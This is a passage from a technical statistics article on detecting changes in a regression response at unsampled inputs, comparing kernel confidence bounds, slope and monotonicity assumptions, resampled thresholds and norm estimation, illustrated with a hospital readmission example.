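To see why false alarms are rare, suppose that both confidence bounds hold and that nothing has changed at x, so $m_1(x) = m_2(x)$. Then

$$|\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)| \le |\hat f_1(x) - m_1(x)| + |m_2(x) - \hat f_2(x)| \le B_1(x) + B_2(x),$$

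and the test does not reject. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to fail, which has probability at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2$. The proof doesn't need the two data sets to be independent. If the bounds hold at all inputs and all times together, so does the level.

The bounds also limit which changes the test can miss. If both bounds hold and the true means at $x$ differ by more than $2\{B_1(x) + B_2(x)\}$, the estimates differ by more than $B_1(x) + B_2(x)$, so the test rejects. How useful this is at an unsampled input depends on how large the bounds are there.

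Including the estimation error in the threshold avoids a known source of false alarms. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) examines kernel-based tests that also rely on regressions and traces their false rejections to regression errors. Choosing a kernel to increase the power of such a test can make the problem worse.

### The confidence bound for kernel ridge regression

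Massiani and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which picks the function that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \{y_i - f(x_i)\}^2 + \lambda \|f\|^2.$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises large or rough functions. The tester fixes the weight λ in advance. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the sampled inputs, $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between x and the sampled inputs, and y the vector of outputs. The solution is

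$$\hat f(x) = k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

For every response in the prior set, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most β·σ(x) at every input and every sample size, where

$$\sigma(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_x,$$

$$\beta = S + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The factor σ(x) measures how weakly the samples constrain the function's value at x. It depends on where the samples lie but not on their outputs. With the Gaussian kernel, it is close to 0 where data are plentiful and approaches 1 far from all data. It has the same formula as the standard deviation in Gaussian process regression, which treats the unknown function as random. Here the function is fixed, and Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that they use the Gaussian process only to design the algorithm.

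The factor β is the same at every x. Its first part, S, covers the error from shrinking the estimate towards zero, and its second part covers noise. The determinant grows with the variety of the inputs. Suppose λ = 1, ρ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.025. If all 100 samples lie at one input, the logarithm of the determinant is ln 101, or about 4.6, and β is 1.35. If they lie at 100 inputs far apart, the logarithm is 100 ln 2, or about 69, and β is 1.88. Requiring greater confidence has a smaller effect. In the first case, reducing δ from 0.025 to 0.001 raises β only to 1.43.

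The proof starts by splitting the error of the estimate into two parts:

$$\hat f - m = -\lambda (V + \lambda I)^{-1} m + (V + \lambda I)^{-1} \sum_i \varepsilon_i k(\cdot, x_i).$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in the i-th output, and V is an operator that depends on where the samples lie. We take the inner product of both sides with k(·, x) to find the error at x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds this error by the product of σ(x) and a factor that does not depend on x. The bound therefore holds at all inputs at once, including those never sampled, whenever a single event about the noise occurs.

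To control the noise at all times, the proof constructs a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The determinant in β comes from averaging many such quantities, a technique called the method of mixtures. The argument holds even when each input depends on earlier inputs and outputs.

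### How the bound developed

The bound comes from research on algorithms for finding the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to sample next. According to Fiedler and colleagues, Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of the form β·σ(x) in 2010, for bounded noise. Its constants are very large. With 100 samples at one input, S = 1, δ = 0.025 and noise of at most 0.1, their formula sets λ to 0.01 and gives a β of almost 900, or more if the range of possible inputs is wide. The formula in the previous subsection gives 5.1 for the same λ.

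That formula follows from results in a doctoral thesis that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori published in 2012. Five years later, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a bound with

$$\beta = S + \rho\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here γ is the maximum information gain, half the largest log-determinant that the same number of inputs could produce. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and all samples at one input, using γ gives a β between 1.37 and 1.89, depending on the range of possible inputs. The thesis bound gives 1.35 because it uses the inputs actually sampled. Fiedler and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers have seldom used the thesis bound, although it is better, and that others have since rediscovered it.

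*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) also extends an earlier bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues from linear functions to an RKHS, and adds a way to estimate the noise variance from the data. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a bound that uses the noise variance and does not depend on the dimension of the space. Using the variance could help the hospital, because a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% return rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, well below the worst case of 0.5.

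Massiani and colleagues extended the thesis bound to outputs with infinitely many coordinates, which they needed in order to compare whole distributions and not just means. Their method replaces each output z with the function κ(·, z), where κ is a second kernel on outputs. If κ is Gaussian, two distributions have the same mean after this replacement only if they are identical. If κ is a polynomial of degree m, the method compares only the first m moments.

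Extending the determinant directly would count the same information once for every output coordinate, giving an infinite result. Massiani and colleagues instead compute the determinant once, from the kernel on inputs, and multiply its logarithm by a measure of the total noise across coordinates. They require this measure to be finite. The hospital does not need this extension, because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its distribution.

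### A worked example

Suppose we have 100 samples from each period, all at a single input $x_0$. The kernel is Gaussian, with λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025 for each period, so the test has level 5%. The true mean responses are a bump and its negative, $m_1(x) = k(x, x_0)$ and $m_2(x) = -k(x, x_0)$, both with norm 1. How far from $x_0$ can the test detect that they differ?

Write c for $k(x, x_0)$. Because all the samples lie at one input, the formulas reduce to

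$$\sigma(x)^2 = 1 - \frac{100}{101}c^2, \qquad \hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x) \approx \frac{200}{101}c.$$

The approximation leaves out the noise, which averages out almost completely over 100 samples. With S = 1, β is 1.346, so the threshold 2βσ(x) is 0.27 at $x_0$ and 2.7 far away. The test rejects where

$$\frac{200}{101}c > 2.69\sqrt{1 - \frac{100}{101}c^2},$$

which holds when c exceeds 0.808, or when x is within about 0.65ℓ of $x_0$. With S = 2, β rises to 2.346 and the test detects the difference only out to about 0.39ℓ.

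| Distance from $x_0$ | True difference | Estimated difference | Threshold, S = 1 | Threshold, S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.25ℓ | 1.94 | 1.92 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 0.5ℓ | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 2.25 |
| ℓ | 1.21 | 1.20 | 2.15 | 3.74 |
| 2ℓ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.67 | 4.65 |

The test has power at unsampled inputs, but it misses a true difference of 1.21 at distance ℓ. Increasing the samples at $x_0$ from 100 to 10,000 per period would shrink the range slightly, to 0.64ℓ, because away from $x_0$, σ(x) would hardly fall while β would rise. Doubling ℓ would double the range without new data, but it would require a stronger assumption about the response.

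The tester also has to choose λ, which affects the thresholds near and far from the data in different ways. With S = 1:

| λ | Threshold at $x_0$ | Threshold far away | Range of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.1 | 0.19ℓ |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.65ℓ |
| 10 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 0.68ℓ |

Most of this limit on range comes from the prior set rather than the test. The argument about two worlds from the previous section shows this for S = 2. If x is at least 0.54ℓ from $x_0$, there is a function g with norm at most 2 that equals 1 at $x_0$ and 0 at x. A world with means g and −g produces the same data at $x_0$ as the true world, but its two means are equal at x. No test with level 5% can therefore have power above 5% beyond 0.54ℓ, however many samples it has at $x_0$. The kernel test already reaches 0.39ℓ.

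With S = 1, the test itself limits how far from $x_0$ it can detect the difference. The bump is the only function with norm at most 1 that equals 1 at $x_0$, so knowing the response at $x_0$ exactly would determine it everywhere. With 100 samples, a tester can be confident that each mean at $x_0$ is within 0.03 of the sample average. Every function of norm at most 1 that is at least 0.97 at $x_0$ stays positive out to about 1.7ℓ, so a test that used this fact directly could detect the difference out to that distance. This advantage depends on S matching the true norm exactly, and Fiedler and colleagues consider even a valid upper bound on the norm very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

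The bound is also conservative at sampled inputs. Suppose the hospital sets S = 1, λ = 1 and ρ = 1/2, and all its patients have the same age and reading. It would need about 200 patients from each period for an even chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 20% to 60%. An ordinary comparison of two proportions would need about a dozen. The bound requires more patients partly because its guarantee covers all inputs and all times, and partly because its inequalities are looser than necessary. If the 34-year-old with the very high reading is several length scales from all the other patients, σ(x) is close to 1 for that patient in both periods, and no number of patients elsewhere will produce a rejection.

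### Certifying that two responses are nearly equal

Since a failure to reject is not evidence that nothing has changed, the hospital may want a positive statement that any change is small. The same two confidence bounds can supply one. If both hold, then

$$|m_1(x) - m_2(x)| \le |\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)| + B_1(x) + B_2(x).$$

Whenever the right-hand side is at most a tolerance ε, the tester can certify that the responses at x differ by at most ε. The certificate depends on the same event as the test, so a tester can report both verdicts at every input with a total error probability of at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2$. Both verdicts can be correct at once if the means differ by a small but detectable amount. Where neither condition holds, the data and the prior set are not enough to decide.

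In the worked example, suppose instead that nothing has changed and the two estimates coincide. With S = 1, the smallest tolerance the tester can certify is the threshold itself, which is 0.27 at $x_0$. The tester can certify a tolerance of 0.5 out to about 0.16ℓ, and a tolerance of 1 out to about 0.37ℓ. Beyond about 0.89ℓ, the computed limit exceeds 2 and is useless, because two functions with norm at most 1 never differ by more than 2.

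A sharper method would not remove the limit in general. If both means equal 0.5 at $x_0$, the prior set with S = 1 still allows them to differ by up to 1.73 far from $x_0$. No valid method could certify a smaller tolerance there, even with unlimited data at $x_0$.

Small tolerances also require a lot of nearby data. With the settings above, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients from each period with the same age and reading to certify that the return rate has changed by no more than 5 percentage points. It has 1,000 from each period, spread over many ages and readings.

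### What the experiments measured

Massiani and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with mean responses drawn from the RKHS of the test's kernel, so the smoothness assumption was true by construction. For most experiments they set the thresholds by resampling the data, because the thresholds from the formula were so conservative that error rates hardly depended on α. Resampling is a heuristic here, and the proven guarantee does not cover it.

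Massiani and colleagues measured error rates using inputs spread evenly over a square with side length 2, a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.5, 100 samples per source and noise of 0.1. When the two sources had the same mean response, the test kept its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. When the sources differed, it missed the difference less often as the norm of the difference grew. A global test by Hu and Lei had similar error rates, but Massiani and colleagues gave it the true noise distribution, which their own test did not use.

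In the experiment on rarely sampled regions, where the pointwise test had the advantage, the sources differed by a single bump of height 1 in the middle of a square with sides of length 6. The bump exceeded 0.01 over about a fifth of the square. If 5% of the data came from that region, each source would have only about five samples there. But the noise was 0.025, a fortieth of the bump's height, so a few samples near the centre were enough to detect the difference.

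These experiments checked for rejections only at inputs that appeared in one of the two data sets, so they do not directly measure power at inputs that appeared in neither.

Another experiment compared sources with equal means but different noise. One source had normal noise, and the other had noise centred on two values, one on each side of zero. The test detected the difference with a Gaussian kernel on outputs, but with a linear kernel, which compares only means, it rejected no more often than chance. When only the means differed, though, Gaussian kernels on outputs missed the difference more often than the linear kernel did.

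The monitoring experiment comes closest to the problem of unsampled inputs. Massiani and colleagues simulated a system whose next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state, plus noise of 0.01. The input is the current state and the output is the next state, which then becomes the next input, so the data are not independent. The matrix preserves lengths, which keeps the state from growing without bound or shrinking to zero. Five runs of 400 steps supplied 2,000 reference points. The monitor then followed a new run and, at every step, compared the latest 50 points with the reference set. After 200 steps, the experimenters replaced A with a different matrix of the same type.

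The monitor detected the change quickly, often before the window contained only data from the new system. In higher dimensions, it needed a larger change to do so. It tested at the states in its window, where the recent system had data but the reference system might have none nearby. After the change, σ(x) for the reference data rose at these states because the new matrix moved the system into regions it had not visited before. Massiani and colleagues suggest that this explains the loss of power in high dimensions.

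The kernel in this experiment was linear, so the prior set contained only linear responses. Under that assumption, reference data inform the test about a state at any distance if they cover its direction well. Even so, the reference data were least informative about the inputs that the change in the system produced. The resampled thresholds are meant for a single analysis, but the experiment tested repeatedly, so there is no guarantee on false alarms over the whole run.

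## Second view: assume only slopes, monotonicity or other shapes

A clinician may have a view on how much one more year of age can change the risk of return, or on whether a worse kidney reading ever lowers that risk. Tests based on assumptions like these need little more than arithmetic. The kernel test, by contrast, needs a number such as the RKHS norm of the return rate, and a clinician can hardly say whether that norm is 1 or 2.

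### A limit on the slope

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose that this holds for the mean responses $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the two periods, and that they differ by g at a sampled input $x_0$. At an input x at distance d from $x_0$, each response can have moved by at most Ld, so

$$|m_2(x) - m_1(x)| \ge g - 2Ld.$$

The responses must therefore differ at x whenever 2Ld < g. For example, suppose L is 5 percentage points per unit of kidney reading, and the return rate at a reading of 6 has risen from 20% to 60%. Then the rate has changed at every reading less than 4 units away. At 4 units, the reference rate could have climbed to 40% and the recent rate fallen to 40%. If all the data lie at a reading of 6, the two-worlds argument applies at distances of 4 units or more, and no test for a change there can have power above its level.

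Real patients have different readings, and their outcomes are noisy. To allow for both, choose n patients from each period without looking at their outcomes, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the two groups' average distances from x. The expected return rate of group i differs from $m_i(x)$ by at most $LD_i$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the noise. A test with level α rejects the null hypothesis at x when the observed rates $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ satisfy

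$$|\bar y_2 - \bar y_1| > L(D_1 + D_2) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With 200 patients per period and α at 5%, the last term is 13.6 percentage points. If the hospital uses the same two groups for every x, the noise is also the same for every x, so the guarantee holds for all inputs at once. The table gives the largest average distance from x at which an observed rise from 20% to 60% leads to a rejection.

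| L, in percentage points per unit | 200 patients per period | 1,000 per period | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 units | 8.5 units | 10 units |
| 5 | 2.6 units | 3.4 units | 4 units |
| 10 | 1.3 units | 1.7 units | 2 units |

The tester must also decide which patients to include. Including patients farther from x reduces the noise but increases the possible bias. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) studies this trade-off for treatment effects in regions where one treatment group is missing. With one input variable, its estimator starts with the data at the edge of the gap and adds data farther away when the goal is less variance.

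L matters much more here than in many other uses of the same assumption. *On the Asymptotics of the Minimax Linear Estimator* (2025) estimates the average effect of raising the minimum wage on youth employment in the places that raised it. Varying the constant from 0.1 to 2 hardly changed the width of its confidence intervals, but at an unsampled input, raising L from 2 to 10 points cuts the range of detection to a fifth. *Smooth Sailing* (2025), which builds Lipschitz-based confidence intervals for spatial data, concludes that L must be chosen using domain knowledge.

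The minimum-wage analysis adapts the assumption to several inputs by setting a separate limit for each. Suppose a clinician allows the return rate to differ by up to half a point per year of age and 5 points per unit of reading. If the nearest large group of patients is 50 years old, with readings 2 units below the 34-year-old's, the return rate in each period could differ between that group and the 34-year-old by 8 + 10 = 18 points. The two periods together could account for 36 points. An observed rise of 40 points in the group would leave 4 points for noise, so the hospital, which has 1,000 patients of all kinds, would need about 2,300 patients like those in the group from each period.

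### Responses that never fall

Now drop the limit on the slope and suppose only that the return rate never falls as the reading rises, in either period. Let a be a lower reading than b, and suppose that the recent rate at a exceeds the reference rate at b. For any x between them,

$$m_2(x) \ge m_2(a) > m_1(b) \ge m_1(x).$$

The return rate has therefore risen at every reading from a to b, however far apart a and b are. If 60% of recent patients with a reading of 4 returned, and 40% of reference patients with a reading of 9 did, the rate has risen by at least 20 points at every reading from 4 to 9, even if the hospital has no patients with readings in between.

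To handle noise, the hospital can compare recent patients whose readings are at most 4 with reference patients whose readings are at least 9. The first group's expected return rate is at most $m_2(4)$, and the second group's is at least $m_1(9)$. With 200 patients in each group, the hospital can reject the null hypothesis at every reading from 4 to 9 if the recent group's observed rate is more than 13.6 points higher. That threshold leaves half of the 5% error probability for the mirror-image test for a fall. The tester doesn't have to supply a slope, a length scale or a norm.

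Monotonicity rules out both constructions that made assumption-free tests powerless at continuous inputs, because in each a return rate falls somewhere as the reading rises.

Monotonicity alone gives low power where the response is steep. If the reference rate rises from 20% at a reading of 4 to 50% at a reading of 9, the recent rate at 4 has to exceed 50% before the argument applies. A uniform rise of 20 points would go undetected across that gap. Monotonicity alone also gives no power above the highest sampled reading, because both rates could climb to 100% there. The assumption may also be false. Patients who die soon after discharge do not return, so the return rate could fall among the very sickest.

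The two assumptions work better together. If the recent rate is higher by g at $x_0$, the gap can shrink above $x_0$ only if the reference rate rises, and below $x_0$ only if the recent rate falls. Either change is at most Ld at distance d, so the difference there is at least g − Ld. This doubles the range of detection and also works beyond the highest reading.

If the return rate also never falls with age, the sample needed for the 34-year-old is much smaller. The 34-year-old's higher reading can shrink the gap seen in the group of 50-year-olds by at most 10 points, by raising the reference rate, and the lower age can shrink it by at most 8, by lowering the recent rate. An observed rise of 40 points then leaves 22 points for noise instead of 4, so fewer than 80 such patients from each period are enough.

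### Swapping outcomes within ordered pairs

Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, use monotonicity to test the global null hypothesis. They assume that the output is stochastically nondecreasing in the input, meaning that a higher input never lowers the probability that the output exceeds any given threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that the return rate never falls as the input rises. With several inputs, the condition applies to two patients only when one is at least as high as the other on every input.

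To look for a rise in the return rate, the test works as follows.

1. Match each of a number of recent patients with a reference patient whose reading is at least as high, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Add up the differences in outcome, recent minus reference, over all pairs. If nothing has changed, the recent patient in a pair is no more likely to return than the reference patient, so a large positive total is evidence of a rise.
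3. Swap the two outcomes within each pair at random, many times. The p-value is the share of swaps that give a total at least as large as the real one.

Suppose that among 100 pairs, only the recent patient returned in 30, only the reference patient returned in 12, and the outcomes matched in the other 58. The p-value is then the probability of at least 30 heads in 42 fair coin tosses, about 0.004.

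The test has its stated level at every sample size, as long as the matching ignores the outcomes. The proof replaces both outcomes in a pair with draws from the average of their two distributions. Swapping the two outcomes then leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the p-value is valid. Going back to the real distributions lowers the recent patient's outcome and raises the reference patient's, which can only make the p-value larger.

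Pairs with very different readings keep the test valid but weaken it. In simulations with 1,000 records and no effect, the test became more conservative as the output rose more steeply with the input. Hore and colleagues prove a limit on the power of any valid test under this assumption. The limit depends on how far the mean response is from the closest monotone function that ignores the period, relative to the noise. The same ratio determines the large-sample power of the best version of their own test.

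Their real-data example concerns diabetes among 768 members of the Pima community in Arizona and assumes that the risk does not fall with age. Ordinary permutation tests linked diabetes to four of six candidate risk factors. Only two of these, glucose and body mass index, remained linked to diabetes after the tests accounted for age. The average p-value for the number of pregnancies rose from 0.001 to more than 0.4. When the researchers replaced the diagnoses with synthetic ones that depended only on age, the average p-values were close to 0.5 for all six factors, as they should be.

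These results concern inputs that occur in the data, but the proof uses only the ordering within each pair. If every pair has a recent patient below x and a reference patient above it, the ordering follows from the pointwise null hypothesis at x, so the same procedure is a valid test at x even if nobody has sampled it. The test needs no Hoeffding margin, so it is sharper than the two-group comparison above.

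### Slopes no more extreme than those already seen

The slope limit needs a number from outside the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take it from the sampled region instead. They assume that the response's slope in each direction reaches its smallest and largest values within the support. With a single input, let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be those values. For x above the support and any $x_0$ in it,

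$$m(x_0) + s_{\min}(x - x_0) \le m(x) \le m(x_0) + s_{\max}(x - x_0).$$

The extrapolation bounds are the tightest limits that any $x_0$ gives. With several inputs, the slopes are measured in the direction from $x_0$ to x. A version of order q makes the same assumption about the q-th derivative, extends the response from $x_0$ with a Taylor polynomial, and allows an error that grows with the q-th power of the distance from $x_0$.

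Comparing these bounds for the two periods gives a test, as comparing confidence bounds did for the kernel method. Suppose the hospital has sampled readings from 1 to 6. At a reading of 6, the return rate was 20% in the reference period and is 40% now. Within the sampled range, the reference rate rose by between 1 and 3 points per unit, and the recent rate rises by between 2 and 5. Under the derivative assumption, the reference rate at a reading of 10 is at most 20 + 4 × 3 = 32%, and the recent rate is at least 40 + 4 × 2 = 48%, so the rate has changed. A Lipschitz limit of 5 points per unit would allow the reference rate to reach 40% and the recent rate to fall to 20%, so it could not show a change. The derivative assumption can show one because its bounds widen with the spread of the slopes rather than their size. If a response is a straight line on the support, its bounds do not widen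 at all.

That same feature makes a wrong assumption dangerous. Suppose the return rate is flat up to a reading of 6, at 20% in the reference period and 30% in the recent one. The kidneys begin to fail past 6, and the rate climbs to 60% at a reading of 10 in both periods. Every slope in the support is zero, so the bounds at 10 are exactly 20% for the reference period and 30% for the recent one. With enough data, the test is almost certain to report a change at 10, where there is none. A Lipschitz limit of 10 points per unit would have allowed for the climb.

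Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the bounds with a procedure they call Xtrapolation. It takes the predictions of any regression method at the sampled inputs and estimates the slope at each input from a local polynomial fit, using a random forest to decide which other points count as neighbours. A penalty discourages slopes that vary erratically. The procedure then inserts the smallest and largest estimated slopes into the formula. The estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of the response and its derivatives converge everywhere on the support. This guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so a test built on it has no proven level at any given sample size.

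For the hospital, the weak point is estimating the slopes. Suppose its 1,000 recent patients are spread evenly over readings from 1 to 6, with a return rate near 30%. A straight line fitted to all of them has a slope with a standard error of about 1 percentage point per unit. For a line fitted to one tenth of the range, the standard error is about 32 percentage points per unit, which would hide any real variation in slope. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) notes more generally that small errors in the sampled region can grow strongly outside it, even when the fit there is excellent.

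Xtrapolation's simulations were easier than this. The responses were piecewise linear and met the assumption by construction, and the noise had a tenth of the response's standard deviation. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600 records, the errors in the bounds shrank for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, but not for linear regression, which could not fit the responses. The width of the bounds was also a better guide to prediction error than distance from the data. Half of the evaluation points lay inside the support, and ranking by distance identified only those as safe. Ranking by width identified about three quarters of all the points as safe.

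The experiments on real data are more informative, because the assumption was not built into the data. Pfister and Bühlmann predicted the leaf mass of trees from their crown area and the age of abalone from measurements such as shell length. They hid one range of crown areas or shell lengths at a time and computed intervals meant to contain 80% of the hidden outcomes. In some ranges, the intervals from standard methods contained less than 80%. The intervals that used the extrapolation bounds contained at least 80% in every range, although they were somewhat too wide. The hospital could run the same check by hiding its patients with the highest readings.

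### Noise in the input and the behaviour of extremes

In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) review several other assumptions used in later work. One that has attracted follow-up work concerns where the noise enters. As *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains, most regression models add noise to the output, so that Y = f(X) + ε, while a pre-additive model adds it to the input, so that Y = f(X + η).

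Noise in the input helps because it carries some sampled inputs past the edge of the support. Suppose that sampled inputs go up to 6, that η lies between −1 and 1 with a known symmetric distribution, and that f is increasing. The outputs at an input of 6 then determine f up to 7, and therefore the median response at every input up to 7. Shen and Meinshausen based their engression method on this idea. *ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outputs that are angles and gives a strictly monotone f as one of the conditions for extrapolation. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses noise inside the function to extrapolate to combinations of inputs from training data that vary only one input at a time. The hospital cannot use engression's result directly, because a strictly monotone function of a continuous quantity cannot produce a yes-or-no outcome.

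Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, offers an assumption that does cover such outcomes. It applies to patients whose measurements, once put on a common scale, are jointly very large. According to Engelke and colleagues, under suitable conditions on the tails, the best classifier for such patients depends, in the limit, only on the proportions between their measurements. A hospital could then learn about the most extreme patients from moderately extreme ones with similar proportions. But the guarantee concerns average error among extreme patients and doesn't bound the response at one x. The 34-year-old is also extreme in only one measurement.

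### Which assumptions could data refute?

| Assumption | What the tester must supply | How the allowance for extrapolation grows with distance | What the data could refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit | L for each input | By 2L per unit | A value of L that is too small for the sampled region |
| Never falls | The direction of the effect | Not at all between sampled inputs, but without limit (short of 100%) above them | A fall within the sampled region |
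| Both together | L and the direction | By L per unit | Either of the above |
| Slopes already seen, first order | Only the choice of order | By the spread between the relevant slopes | Nothing, since it restricts only unsampled inputs |

The assumption that requires the least from the expert is thus the one that the data cannot contradict. Pfister and Bühlmann call their condition uncheckable, and success on hidden ranges supports it only by analogy. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example of two functions that nearly match on one range but differ widely outside it. Within π of zero, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01, so with enough noise no test on data from that range can tell them apart. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. A Lipschitz limit of 1 would exclude the polynomial, but the tester would have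 to get that limit from a source other than the data.

Data can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) derives the exact range of values that a Lipschitz function can take at a new input, given noise-free data. If the outputs at two data points differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs, no such function fits them and the range is empty. With noisy data, the difference must exceed this limit by more than the margin for error to rule out L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that L is a maximum over all inputs, so if some are unsampled, the data can give a lower confidence bound on L but never an upper one.

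## Third view: estimate the smoothness bound from the data

The kernel test needs a norm bound, which engineers cannot currently derive from the prior knowledge they typically have, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). The test's theoretical threshold is also conservative and can be hard to compute for infinite-dimensional outputs. Massiani and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on the data. Researchers in safe control have tried to estimate the norm itself.

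### Setting the threshold by resampling

The theoretical threshold at x is $\beta_1\sigma_1(x) + \beta_2\sigma_2(x)$. Massiani and colleagues keep each σ, which depends only on where the samples lie, and replace each β with a number they obtain by bootstrapping (resampling the data). They do this for each source as follows.

1. Draw two new data sets at random, with replacement, from the source's own data. Each is as large as the original.
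2. Fit kernel ridge regression to both. Since both came from the same source, the test should not report any difference between the two fits.
3. Over a grid of inputs, find the smallest β at which the test would not reject anywhere. This is the largest value of $|\hat f(x) - \hat f'(x)| / \{\sigma(x) + \sigma'(x)\}$ on the grid, where the primes mark the second data set.
4. Repeat many times and take a high quantile of the results. For a 5% level split equally between the two sources, it is the 97.5% quantile.

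In simulations, the resampled threshold missed fewer real differences than the theoretical one, even though Massiani and colleagues computed the theoretical one with the true noise variance. The test's false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen level when there was enough data but exceeded it on small data sets. In *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, Cai and Low (2004) note a similar problem with bootstrap intervals, which often contain the true value less frequently than they should.

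The price is the proven level. The resampled threshold has none at any sample size, and the procedure doesn't attempt to cover repeated testing.

### Why resampling misses errors far from the data

The term S in the theoretical β covers the error that a fit makes by shrinking towards zero and by extrapolating. Two fits to resampled data share most of this error, so it largely cancels in step 3, leaving mostly noise.

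In the earlier worked example, each period has 100 samples, all at one input $x_0$, and the true means are a bump and its negative. Resampling gives a β of about 0.16, compared with 1.35 from the formula with S = 1.

| Distance from $x_0$ | Estimated difference | Threshold from the formula, S = 1 | Resampled threshold | Smallest norm of a response equal to 1 at $x_0$ and 0 at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
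| 0.5ℓ | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| ℓ | 1.20 | 2.15 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 2ℓ | 0.27 | 2.67 | 0.31 | 1.01 |

The resampled test rejects out to about 1.9ℓ, three times as far as before. But suppose the true means are g and −g, where g equals 1 at $x_0$ and 0 at distance ℓ, which is possible with a norm of only 1.26. The two means are then equal at distance ℓ, but the data have the same distribution as before, so the test still rejects there close to 100% of the time, when its false-alarm rate should be 5%.

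This example is extreme because all the samples share one input. When inputs are spread out, the two resampled data sets leave out different points, so some of the extrapolation error does show up in step 3. But neither resampled set can contain a point from a region where the original data had none. The simulations by Massiani and colleagues drew inputs from the whole square, so they did not test this case.

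### Estimating the norm with random functions

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by experiment, trying only settings that the algorithm predicts are safe. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, predicts safety with a kernel confidence bound, so it too needs a bound on the norm. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) proposes an algorithm of the same name that estimates the norm bound during the experiments.

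PACSBO starts with a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms. The network predicts a function's norm from the norm of the current fit and a measure of how densely the samples cover the range of settings. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the samples up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernel bumps. The data determine the weights of the bumps at the sampled settings, and the algorithm places the other bumps at random and draws their weights from a fixed interval. If the prediction is below the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error, PACSBO generates more functions and eventually multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

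The guarantee also requires that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that any number above the average plus the margin is a valid bound with the stated probability.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a quantile. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm and discards the r largest. With the settings in their experiments, r must satisfy

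$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{1000}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\, 0.9^{1000-i} \le 0.01.$$

This allows the algorithm to discard just under 80 functions, so the estimate can be as low as the 92nd percentile of the random norms, unless the neural network predicts a higher value. We now assume that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, we can be 99% confident that the estimate has at least a 90% probability of equalling or exceeding the true norm.

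The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions with norms between 1 and 10. However, these functions were sums of bumps at random places, much like the algorithm's own random functions, so the assumption was close to true by construction. In six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, the algorithm improved performance without a safety violation.

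Both algorithms also tuned a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep upright. PACSBO collected 15 samples and the later algorithm ran for 30 iterations, both without a failure. These runs show that the method works on hardware, but they can't show that the estimate exceeded the true norm, because the pendulum's true norm is unknown.

With few samples, the estimate depends mostly on the user's settings. In one PACSBO example, the true norm was 1, and each random function had 100 bumps with weights between −1 and 1. Before fitting to data, such a function typically has a norm of about $\sqrt{100/3}$, or 5.8. PACSBO's bound was 5.71 with five samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

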